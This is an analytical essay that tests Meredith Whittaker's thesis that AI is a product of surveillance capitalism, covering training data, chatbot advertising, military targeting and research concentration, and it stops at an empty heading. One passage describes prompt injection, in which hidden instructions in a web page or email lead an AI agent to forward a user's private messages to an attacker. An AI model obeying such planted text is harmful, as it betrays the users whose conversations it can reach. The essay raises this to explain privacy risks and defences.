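# Meredith Whittaker's thesis that AI is a product of surveillance capitalism

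## What Whittaker claims about AI and surveillance

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the American nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She argues that modern AI grew out of the business of collecting data about people to sell advertising. On her account, that business gave a few internet companies the training data and compute that today's AI depends on. Training data is the text, images and other records from which a model learns, and compute is the chips, data centres and processing time needed to train and run it. She concludes that the spread of AI adds to the power of those companies.

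### From Google to Signal

Whittaker joined Google in 2006, founded its Open Research group and co-founded M-Lab, a network that measures internet performance. TIME magazine traces her view of AI to about 2013, when Google was reorganising itself around machine learning and someone asked Whittaker, who controlled a budget, to pay for a system that would predict genocides. She wanted to know how anyone would define genocide for the system, and what would happen if its output swayed a decision. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US government's mass collection of internet data came at roughly the same time. Whittaker began to study AI and concluded that it relied on quantities of data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had.

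Two protests made Whittaker known outside Google. The first was against Project Maven, a contract under which Google was to develop machine vision for the US military's drone programme. Whittaker wrote a letter opposing it that more than 3,000 employees signed, and Google did not renew the contract. In November 2018 she helped organise a walkout of over 20,000 employees, mainly over the company's handling of sexual harassment claims.

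The following April, she and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliation in an internal letter that Fortune (2019) obtained. Whittaker wrote that she could keep her job only if she stopped working on AI ethics and left AI Now. She had started the institute with the researcher Kate Crawford in 2017, according to AI Now Institute's *Google Walkout Organizer Leaves Company After Claims of Retaliation*. A Google spokesperson denied any retaliation and said that employees commonly get new assignments as business needs change. Whittaker resigned in July 2019. By her account, Google forced her out by changing her job until she could not accept it.

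From late 2021 Whittaker advised Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, on AI and corporate concentration, and in September 2022 she became president of Signal. The job gives her a stake in the argument, because Signal competes with the products of companies she criticises. It has also shown her how hard it is to build and fund software without their methods. Signal tries to hold almost no data about its users, and she told Hinchliffe (2022), in *Signal president Meredith Whittaker is building an alternative*, that a donation system that stores no names or card numbers was far harder to build than an ordinary one. Running the app costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Much of the early money came from Brian Acton, who had made a fortune by selling WhatsApp to Facebook.

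### How the surveillance business model works

Whittaker set out the argument most fully in a speech in Hamburg in May 2024, when she accepted the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize. THE NEW INSTITUTE's *Meredith Whittaker receives the Helmut-Schmidt Future Award 2024* (2024) reports that the jury praised her commitment to the "responsible and humane development of AI". In the speech, which sarcozona reposted in full, she asks why AI is suddenly everywhere and answers with a history of the commercial internet.

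Whittaker's account starts with two decisions of the Clinton administration, which she dates to 1996. The administration put no limits on the data that private companies could collect, although advocates and some of its own agencies had warned about privacy. It also endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the internet. Whittaker draws on the scholar Matthew Crain, whose book *Profit over Privacy* (2021) argues that surveillance advertising resulted from political choices and industry lobbying rather than from the technology. She slightly overstates the case when she says there were no restrictions at all, because in 1998 Congress limited the collection of data from children under 13. For adults, though, the government mostly left online privacy to industry, and the US still had no general federal privacy law when she spoke.

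Advertising gave companies a reason to use that freedom. Advertisers want to reach the people most likely to buy, so a website with more information about its visitors can charge advertisers more. In Whittaker's example, a platform has records of what millions of people have done, finds that people with records similar to a certain user's bought scooters, and shows that user a scooter advertisement. More records may improve the guess, so the platform keeps collecting them. The guess is often wrong, as Whittaker says, but a mistaken scooter advertisement does little harm.

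Through the 2000s, the companies that ran search engines, social networks, marketplaces and advertising exchanges invested in gathering and processing data faster. A large data centre handles each record more cheaply than a small one (an economy of scale), and a social network becomes more useful to each member as others join (a network effect). Both effects favour companies that started early. Whittaker adds that US trade agreements and diplomatic influence spread the American approach to Europe, while China kept its market closed and built its own platforms. A handful of companies therefore already had plenty of data and computing power by 2012, when researchers showed that old AI techniques worked far better with more of both.

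Governments gained as well. In Schweizer Monat's *When AI systems are used, they are usually used for surveillance*, Whittaker argues that the US let the model flourish partly because companies can collect data that intelligence agencies may not. She cites a Nebraska case in which Facebook turned over private messages between a mother and daughter, and prosecutors used them to convict both over an illegal abortion. The case shows that the state can obtain data that companies hold. It is weaker evidence that the state held back from regulating for that reason, because the lobbying that Crain describes would also explain the lack of regulation.

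### Zuboff's surveillance capitalism and Morozov's objection

This economy is better known as surveillance capitalism, a term that Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School made famous. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she describes how a company such as Google records more about its users than it needs to run its service, uses software to turn the extra data into predictions of what they will do next, and sells those predictions to business customers, at first advertisers. She argues that because predictions are worth most when they come true, companies then learn to steer behaviour as well as predict it. She worries most about the loss of personal autonomy.

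Whittaker usually says "surveillance business model" rather than "surveillance capitalism", and her account differs from Zuboff's in several ways. Zuboff focuses on Google's discovery, around 2001, that leftover data could target advertisements, while Whittaker starts with government policy some years earlier. Whittaker is also less interested in the predictions than in the infrastructure behind them: the data centres, the technical staff and the products that already reach billions of people. Companies can put this infrastructure to new uses, which is why, as she told TIME, the winners of the surveillance business could "repackage" their technology as intelligence and take it into "any market they want". She is more concerned with who holds power over whom than with what happens to the individual mind, which is Zuboff's concern. "Power asymmetry thrives on information asymmetry," she told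 Hendrix (2023), in *A Conversation with Meredith Whittaker, President of Signal*. Zuboff also writes about monopoly and intelligence agencies, so the difference is one of emphasis.

In "Capitalism's New Clothes", a 2019 essay for *The Baffler*, the critic Evgeny Morozov argued that Zuboff treats surveillance as a rogue form of capitalism with drives of its own, and so excuses ordinary capitalism. In his view, companies want profits and a market position that rivals cannot attack. They collect data when it serves those goals, and will switch to other methods when those work better. A ban on surveillance could therefore leave most of their power in place.

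Whittaker already accepts much of this. In the prize speech she says that shareholder capitalism's pursuit of endless growth ultimately drives these corporations, and she told Hinchliffe that a board would dismiss a chief executive who acted on a bad conscience. But she also calls mass surveillance, and the business model behind it, "the root" of the technology now sold as AI, and the objection does apply to that claim. If the search for profit is the root, companies with enough capital might have built much the same AI with money from software licences, cloud rents or investors. Surveillance would then be only the way they happened to fund it. Unless Whittaker can show that this made a difference, "surveillance" only identifies which companies were rich in 2012.

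### Why Whittaker calls AI "a marketing term"

Whittaker begins her argument in the speech by defining AI as "a marketing term, not a technical term of art". She supports this with the origin of the name, which the computer scientist John McCarthy coined for a 1956 summer workshop. According to Whittaker, McCarthy wanted to avoid cybernetics, the established field of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and wanted a phrase that would attract grants from the US government, which was then spending heavily on Cold War research.

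McCarthy's later recollections are evidence for both motives. But he and three colleagues sent their 1955 proposal, which had the new phrase in its title, to the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity. Large-scale military funding for AI came later, so the coining of the name is weak evidence of a tie to the Cold War state.

Choosing the name "artificial intelligence" to win a grant would prove little about the technology, since such a name can still refer to something real. The name matters to Whittaker's argument because people have applied it for seventy years to methods that have little in common. If no single science was maturing over that period, scientific progress of that kind cannot explain the boom, which leaves room for an economic explanation. A critic can grant that the label is loose and still reply that neural networks, the family of methods behind most current systems,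 are one coherent technique that researchers kept improving. Whittaker concedes that new designs have appeared since 2012 but holds that data and compute still determine who wins.

### From the 2021 essay to the prize speech

Whittaker's thesis initially emphasized concentration more than surveillance. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that AI's celebrated advances came from concentrated data and compute, and that reliance on them gives a few companies power over institutions and research. The essay's abstract does not contain the word "surveillance".

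Whittaker's emphasis had shifted by 2023. In June she said at a Bloomberg event that "AI is a surveillance technology", according to HOLO's *Venn Diagram of AI Concerns and Privacy Concerns a Circle* (2023). That September she told the start-up conference TechCrunch Disrupt that AI "requires the surveillance business model", as reported by Maruccia in *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss*. Her argument covered how AI is used as well as how it is trained. She described a camera that uses facial recognition to produce "pseudo-scientific" data about a passer-by's mood, and said that employers, governments and border authorities buy such systems and then make decisions about the people in view.

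In the same talk she mentioned an exception, a small AI model that Signal uses to find faces in a photograph so that the user can blur them. The model runs on the phone without sending data anywhere. This example refutes "AI is a surveillance technology" as a statement about all AI. It does not refute the version she gave Schweizer Monat, that AI systems in use are "usually" used for surveillance, but supporting that claim requires a count of how often they are.

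In her 2024 speech, Whittaker connects these two arguments, saying that AI "grew out of this toxic model" and that the companies the model enriched now sell AI to armies. She compares the scooter advertisement with the signature strikes of the US drone war, in which operators chose targets because their recorded behaviour resembled that of terrorists. She then turns to Lavender. According to the Israeli publication *+972*, the Israeli army used this system in Gaza to put people on a kill list by the same kind of resemblance. Whittaker concludes that Lavender "almost certainly" relied on large US cloud companies, because few others can store and process so much data. She infers this from what such a system needs and cites no document to confirm it. Her comparison with advertising is also limited, because two systems can share a logic without one having developed from the other.

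As remedies, Whittaker proposes smaller models, trained on data people have created for the purpose, and shared infrastructure that is accountable to the public. If such AI is possible, surveillance is a feature of the present industry rather than of machine learning itself. Whittaker has kept to her thesis since. In early 2026, in AI Now Institute's *Open Source*, she again said that concentrated data and powerful computing systems are what is really new about current AI. Mohan (2026) reports in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* that in October she dismissed forecasts of an AI apocalypse and said the danger lay in careless use.

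### Four claims and three meanings

Whittaker presents all this as a single story, but it contains four claims that call for different evidence.

| Claim | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The surveillance business model supplied the data and compute that made modern AI possible | The decisive data or machines came from elsewhere |
| Dependence | Large-scale AI still needs data and compute that only a few firms control | Outsiders build comparable systems without those firms |
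| Use | AI in use gathers more data about people and mostly serves the powerful against those with less power | Most AI in use does neither |
| Entrenchment | Relying on AI therefore adds to the power of the firms that control it | Rivals, customers or the public gain power as AI spreads |

Each of these claims could be true while another is false. If advertising money paid for the breakthroughs of the 2010s, but newcomers can now train good models on licensed data and cheap chips, then the origin claim is true and the dependence claim is false. If governments paid for the breakthroughs, but only five companies can afford to train models, then the dependence claim is true and the origin claim is false. A police force that runs a free face-recognition model on its own server supports the use claim without relying on a cloud company. An accountant who pays one of the tech giants for an AI spreadsheet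 assistant adds to that company's income, even if the assistant isn't used to watch anyone.

The entrenchment claim relies on the others more than any of the four, because Whittaker infers it from the dependence claim. If the dependence claim fails, she loses her main reason for expecting AI to strengthen the same companies. The companies might still gain by building AI into phones, browsers and office software that people already use.

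The phrase "product of surveillance capitalism" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to what caused AI, what AI is made from, or whom it serves. Wool merchants, for example, paid for many medieval English parish churches, but the churches were made of stone and served their parishes. Whittaker's critics and supporters can talk past each other if they use the phrase in different senses. The origin claim uses the causal sense, in which AI is a product of surveillance if it would not have arrived when it did, or in its present form, without the surveillance business.

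In the material sense, AI is a product of surveillance if its training data came from watching people. Whittaker makes this claim too. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her telling *Slate* that the companies train their systems on data "gathered through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business model". The qualification matters because a log of someone's searches is very different training data from a public encyclopedia article. In the sense of purpose, AI is a product of surveillance if it serves to watch and sort people, regardless of its training data or who paid for it. An employer could use a model trained only on out-of-copyright novels to scan employees' messages for signs of dissent, while a model trained on private messages could be used only to translate recipes.

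## Whether AI is made from surveillance data and extends surveillance

Whittaker's main evidence for the origin claim is AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised objects in photographs far better than any earlier program. In a televised conversation, *The AI series AI and Surveillance Capitalism Studio B Unscripted* (2024), she said that researchers had combined techniques from the late 1980s with data and servers that were "sort of the product of this surveillance advertising business model". She is right that the techniques were mostly old and that data and computing power made the difference. But the team that built AlexNet did not use an advertising company's data centres or user records.

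### What AlexNet did and who built it

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. They entered it in an annual contest in which programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories such as "husky" and "barber chair". *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported that all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, while a single network failed on 18.2%.

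A network of this kind passes the numbers that encode a picture through layers of simple calculations to produce a score for each category. During training, the program compares the scores with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how much each adjustable number, or weight, contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly. Hinton and two colleagues made this procedure, called backpropagation, widely known in 1986. AlexNet's convolutional design, in which the same small detector scans every part of the picture, also goes back to the 1980s.

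In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that such networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Whittaker's account is close to this, but she goes slightly too far in saying that the approach contained nothing new. AlexNet also used two recent refinements. A simpler formula for each unit made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off units at random during training, kept the network from merely memorising its examples.

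Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold for video games. The computer was in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Google had tried something similar earlier that year, using 16,000 processor cores and 10 million frames from YouTube videos, but got weaker results on the same kind of pictures. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024), which Whittaker co-wrote, notes that graphics chips let graduate students beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors.

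A Swiss laboratory, Hsu notes, had already won four smaller image contests in 2011 with a convolutional network trained on graphics chips, so not everything depended on one gifted team.

### Where ImageNet's pictures and labels came from

AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection conceived by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in 2006. She wanted pictures for every noun in English. Her team took the nouns from WordNet, a database of words and their relations, and used them as queries on the photo-sharing site Flickr and on search engines. Then they paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether each picture matched its noun. By August 2014 the collection contained 14.2 million pictures, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). About 49,000 workers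 in 167 countries did the labelling, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

Whether building ImageNet counts as surveillance depends on the definition. A narrow definition covers only tracking what people do, as an advertising company does when it logs searches and clicks. ImageNet doesn't meet it, because the dataset consists of pictures from public web pages, labeled by paid workers. A broad definition includes taking anything from or about people without their consent, which would cover much of ImageNet. *Large image datasets* (2020) makes that case, arguing that universities and companies amassed pictures of people who had never agreed to it and often did not know.

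*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found 562,626 faces in the contest's pictures. At least one face appeared in 17% of the pictures, although only three of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people. When the researchers blurred the faces and retrained a range of standard networks, including AlexNet, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The dataset behind the breakthrough therefore exposed hundreds of thousands of faces that were hardly needed to achieve it. Blurring is only a partial remedy, since clothing or height can still identify someone and the photographers have not been asked for permission.

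### The best reply: who paid for the next decade

A defender of Whittaker can say that this focuses on the wrong moment. Flickr belonged to Yahoo, an advertising company, and advertising also paid for the search engines used to find the pictures. People had filled the web with photographs partly because advertising-funded sites let them do so for free. Google then bought the small company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had formed. Within a year or two, Google, Facebook and Baidu were using deep neural networks in their products, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training that had once been done in a bedroom soon needed buildings full of chips, and advertising profits paid for many of them.

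This reply supports only part of the origin claim. It makes advertising a leading funder of the expansion after 2012, which is a weaker role than supplying the data and compute for the breakthrough. Advertising also wasn't the only source of money. Microsoft, which funded much of OpenAI's growth, earns most of its money from software and cloud services, and video gamers had paid for Nvidia's early chips. Morozov's objection is strong here, because these were ordinary corporate profits from several kinds of business. The most plausible version of the claim is that without surveillance advertising, modern AI would still have arrived, but with partly different owners and later, though how much later is a guess.

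### What current models learn from

AlexNet's training data is also a poor guide to what chatbots are trained on. Developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders rely heavily on privacy policies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The table sorts the main sources of training data by the two definitions.

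| Source | Surveillance in the narrow sense (tracking behaviour)? | Surveillance in the broad sense (taking without consent)? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text and images | Rarely | Usually |
| Licensed books, news and posts | No | Sometimes, when a site sells what its users wrote |
| Pirated books | No | Yes |
| Users' conversations with chatbots | Yes, if the company keeps and reuses them | Yes, for users who don't know about the default |
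| Records from a company's other products | Often | Often |
| Work by paid writers and raters | No | No |
| Synthetic data and automatically checked tasks | No | Only through the material they build on |

Most of the text used in the first and longest stage of training a language model comes from the public web. Five of the six developers acknowledge using public web text, and Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training. Even when the text contains personal details, its author usually chose to publish it, though not to train AI.

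Books raise a question of property more than privacy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta say they license some data, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A licence does not always mean that the writer consented. For example, Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit for its users' posts.

Training on users' conversations comes much closer to what Whittaker describes. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to do this by default, although for Amazon they had to infer it from a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it reversed the default in late 2025. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for thirty days if the user refuses. Business customers' chats are generally not used for training unless the customer agrees. People who are ill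 or in debt may tell a chatbot things they would not type into a form, but only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training.

Microsoft and Meta have both described in their policies what data they use to train AI. Microsoft stated that it uses data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's "interactions with ads". Meta said that it uses posts and photographs from its social networks, but not private messages. Bing searches and clicks on advertisements are surveillance data even in the narrowest sense. The policies show what the companies allow themselves to use, but they give little indication of how much such records improve a model. The records are probably more useful for the AI systems that rank posts and choose advertisements, which are the clearest case of AI made from surveillance.

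Some training data comes from sources other than surveillance. Whittaker told Schweizer Monat that "huge numbers of human workers" label and assess the data, and companies pay people to write model answers or to choose the better of two replies. The complaint about this work concerns wages and working conditions. Developers also train models on text that other models generated, and on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 how it had trained its R1 model to reason largely in this way. Checking a proof or running a program requires no information about anyone. As models gain more of their ability from such tasks, the material sense of Whittaker's thesis, that AI is made from watching people, becomes less true of them, though not false, because the models still start from text that people wrote.

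### Advertising comes to chatbots

The claim that AI extends surveillance concerns what happens after training. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming reported that nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, which doesn't support the idea that AI is usually used for surveillance. But they learned this by using software to sort more than a million conversations that OpenAI had kept, so even using a chatbot to plan a meal can leave a record.

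At a conference in June 2024, Whittaker said that training a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that companies were under "deep pressure" to earn a return. Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* paraphrases her as predicting that companies would inevitably try to pay for AI by selling personal information. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort".

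OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. The company chose the advertisements based on the topic of the conversation and, unless users turned personalisation off, their past chats. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to select the posts and advertisements they see, in most countries outside Europe. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics for this targeting.

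Read literally, the prediction failed, because Meta and OpenAI both say they don't give chats to advertisers. They sell advertisers the chance to reach people based on their chats. But Google and Facebook built their businesses this way, so Whittaker was right about both Meta and OpenAI in her usual sense of the surveillance business model. OpenAI's case is more telling because it began without an advertising business and turned to one as its costs rose, while Meta would have had reason to use the chats however cheap its models were.

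She was wrong that this was inevitable for everyone. OpenAI earned most of its 2025 revenue from subscriptions, and Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, said in February 2026 that it would keep advertisements out of its chatbot Claude. Subscriptions remove one motive for profiling users, but companies still have a motive to train on what users write, as Anthropic's change of default shows.

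### AI agents and encrypted messages

Whittaker now talks less about advertising than about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own across a user's apps and accounts. Her argument depends on how end-to-end encrypted apps such as Signal work. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so neither the company that carries it nor anyone who intercepts it can read it. The text is still readable on both phones, and an agent with access to the screen or the app can read it there too. If the agent's model runs in a data centre, the agent then sends the text to a company that encryption was meant to keep out.

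Whittaker's favourite example is a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that Microsoft's Copilot would do a family's Christmas shopping after learning from group chats what each person wanted. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, she said Copilot would need access to her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal messages, and permission to write to her siblings in her name. She said this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal. Her siblings may also never have agreed to let Copilot read what they wrote.

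Outsiders could exploit the same access. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that can both read and send messages might then forward private conversations to the attacker. In *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025), Whittaker says such access "nullifies our reason for being". In response to worries about its own messaging apps, Meta says its assistant sees only the messages people choose to share with it. That is a safeguard, and it shows that the danger depends on how much access an agent gets, though an agent that does someone's Christmas shopping needs a great deal.

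In November 2026 Signal began to block AI assistants. On Android, the app now turns on its "Screen security" setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, and on Apple's iOS 27 it has a new "Block Siri AI" setting. The protection is on by default, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Users can't take screenshots in Signal unless they switch it off. Signal had used a similar method against Recall, a Windows feature that stores pictures of the screen in a searchable database, and admitted then that blocking screen capture could also break screen readers for people with poor sight.

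Signal can't reliably provide this defence on Mac computers or on every Android phone, and the defence doesn't stop an agent from finding messages in local files, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *Signal is blocking screenshots*. Both people in a conversation also need it. Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for proper tools to keep agents out, which supports Whittaker's wider point about power, because whoever controls the operating system decides whether an app can keep messages private.

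### AI that only the user can read

Even so, AI does not technically require surveillance. Signal's face-blurring tool is one counterexample, but it is a small model that performs one task, and a defender of Whittaker could argue that it doesn't show a useful chatbot can be built without surveillance.

Confer, a chatbot service run by Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, is a counterexample to the idea that using AI requires surveillance. Marlinspike says that only users can read their chats. Confer processes them inside a sealed part of the server's chips, which is meant to shut out even the people who run the server, though users still have to trust the chip makers and Confer's design. Like the blurring tool, Confer also needs a trained model, and its privacy protections leave open what data that model was trained on.

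Marlinspike also describes surveillance unrelated to advertising. In Constantin (2026), *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, he objects that AI companies score everything their users do for signs of misuse and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He would rather they monitored the models for bad tendencies. That would not obviously stop a person from using a well-behaved model to plan a crime, so there is a conflict between privacy and preventing harm. Even a company funded entirely by subscriptions would face it.

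### From advertising profiles to kill lists

Whittaker's gravest example of AI extending surveillance is military targeting. She is right that Lavender's method resembles the one used to target the scooter advertisement. According to the Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to *+972* in 2024, Lavender started with data on known militants, looked for patterns such as frequent changes of phone, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. They said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

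The officers also said that the army had approved Lavender after a sample check found it about 90% accurate, and that some of them spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. At that accuracy, about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would be wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

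The comparison is weaker as history. The US was carrying out signature strikes in Pakistan by 2008, four years before AlexNet, and its analysts relied on drone video and intercepted communications. Lavender's data likewise came from a state's surveillance of a population under its control. Armies and intelligence agencies have their own reasons to watch people and did so long before online advertising. Technology companies give them more capacity to do it. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and *+972* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and the following month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. This bears out Whittaker's suspicion that such surveillance relies on American cloud companies, though it doesn't establish that Lavender did.

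A dispute in early 2026 tested whether an AI company would refuse this kind of work. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an argument much like Whittaker's. He said that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon said that it had no intention of conducting such surveillance and that a supplier should not set limits beyond the law. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

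The episode counts against the idea that AI companies will always serve the powerful, since Anthropic risked losing a large customer by refusing. It also supports Whittaker's fear about what the data trade makes possible, because the records Amodei had in mind come largely from apps and advertising. Anthropic said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so its refusal to support mass surveillance did not protect people outside the United States.

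## Whether a few firms control AI and the research on it

Whittaker made her fullest case for the dependence claim in "The Steep Cost of Capture", her 2021 essay for the computing magazine *Interactions*. The essay is as much about universities as about companies. She argues that if a few firms own what AI research requires, they also gain a say in what researchers find out about AI and about the firms themselves.

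### The argument of "The Steep Cost of Capture"

Whittaker argues that data and compute, rather than "fundamental scientific breakthroughs", produced AI's advances in the 2010s. A university can't build up enough of either by itself, so academics who want to work on the most admired kind of AI need help from big tech companies. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of the ties she describes, including company-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness".

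Whittaker thinks this dependence affects what academics say, because companies punish some critics and co-opt others. In a passage that the sociologist Antonio Casilli shared with a mailing list, she writes that companies fund "their weakest critics", often AI ethics bodies that treat the industry's present form as given. She also scorns "bias bounties", prizes for finding discriminatory behaviour in software, because they treat what she regards as a problem of power as a bug for engineers to fix.

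Government money can strengthen the large firms' hold on AI research. A US commission on AI and national security, "populated by tech executives" in Whittaker's words, wanted to "democratize" research by giving academics more computing power. Whittaker worries that if the government rents that power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, public spending will enrich them and tie more academics to their systems. The National AI Research Resource, which opened as a pilot in January 2024, partly bears this out. It included $20 million of Microsoft cloud credits, but also supercomputers at government laboratories and universities, so the government can provide computing power without renting it from these firms. In a series of posts, Whittaker has raised a more basic objection, asking whether AI deserves money that could go to libraries, parks and schools.

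### The Cold War and the missile-defence critic

Whittaker illustrates the harm of such dependence with the Cold War, when the US military paid for much of American science. One of her sources, *Science: contemporary censorship* (Martin, 2001), describes how funding steers research without banning any of it. Military funding shaped the agenda in computing and oceanography, while almost nobody paid for research on nonviolent resistance. Scientists also learn to avoid subjects that will cost them grants. Martin calls this self-censorship the most insidious kind because "it leaves no trace", which also makes it very hard to measure.

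Some officials were blunter. In 1986 Donald Hicks, who ran the Pentagon's research, said he was free to withhold money from academics who spoke out against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles.

Whittaker also cites the case of Aldric Saucier, an Army scientist who accused the programme's managers of waste. In February 1992 the Army gave him notice of dismissal for "unacceptable performance", Deseret News reported. Whistleblower law put the dismissal on hold while the Pentagon investigated his complaints. In April the Army suspended his security clearance, alleging that he had lied about his degrees since it hired him 23 years earlier. His lawyer said Saucier had never claimed a degree from the University of California, Los Angeles. But *Star Wars Whistle-Blower Loses His Security Clearance* (Lardner, 1992) reports that Saucier told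 a reporter in November 1991 that he had one.

Martin suggests asking whether an employer would treat someone with the same record but harmless opinions the same way. The Army's sudden interest in a form from 1969 makes equal treatment seem unlikely. But any employer might dismiss a scientist for inventing a degree, so Hicks's remark is better evidence.

The parallel with technology companies is imperfect, because a researcher who annoys one company can seek money from another, or from a charity. After Google forced Timnit Gebru out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper critical of large language models (Google said she had resigned), she founded an independent institute with $3.7 million from foundations. That is enough to employ researchers and publish criticism, but not to train a large model.

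### Resources or science?

Whittaker repeated in her 2024 speech, in a passage that HOLO quotes, that the AI boom is not the result of "novel scientific approaches". Researchers have tried to measure how much new methods contributed, usually by estimating how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Compute grew roughly ten-million-fold over about the same period. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, better methods supplied nearly two-fifths of the progress. Compute supplied more, but the share from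 better methods is far too large for "resources, not science" to be right.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT then tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed without them. Together, the tweaks they tested saved less than tenfold. The big gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and it grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

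This happens because the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. If a model's avoidable error falls as a power of the compute C, with exponent a for the old design and a larger exponent b for the new one, then the new design can match the old one with compute proportional to C^(a/b). It therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1−a/b), which grows with C. Someone with a data centre gains much more from this than someone with a small budget, who hardly notices the improvement.

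Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a 3,360-fold saving in compute. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of it, again counting in multiplications. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in their experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, about half as many as AlexNet. Ho and colleagues had looked for gains of this kind in published results and judged them negligible.

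If the MIT group is right, Whittaker is wrong about the science, because the transformer was a real advance, but largely right about who benefits, because it made owning a lot of compute more valuable. The causation may run the other way, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because companies were scaling up at the time. A field with less compute might have looked for different methods.

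That would suit the paper Whittaker wrote with Gaël Varoquaux and Sasha Luccioni, which argues that AI researchers overvalue scale and that smaller models are good enough for many practical tasks. It fits less well with her claim that data and compute decide who wins. She can hold both views if the field should care less about the contest that data and compute decide. A hospital that wants to sort its letters probably doesn't need the largest model. The argument is weaker for the hardest work because, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, language models' better general prediction has come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

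### The acceleration of 2026 and trade secrets

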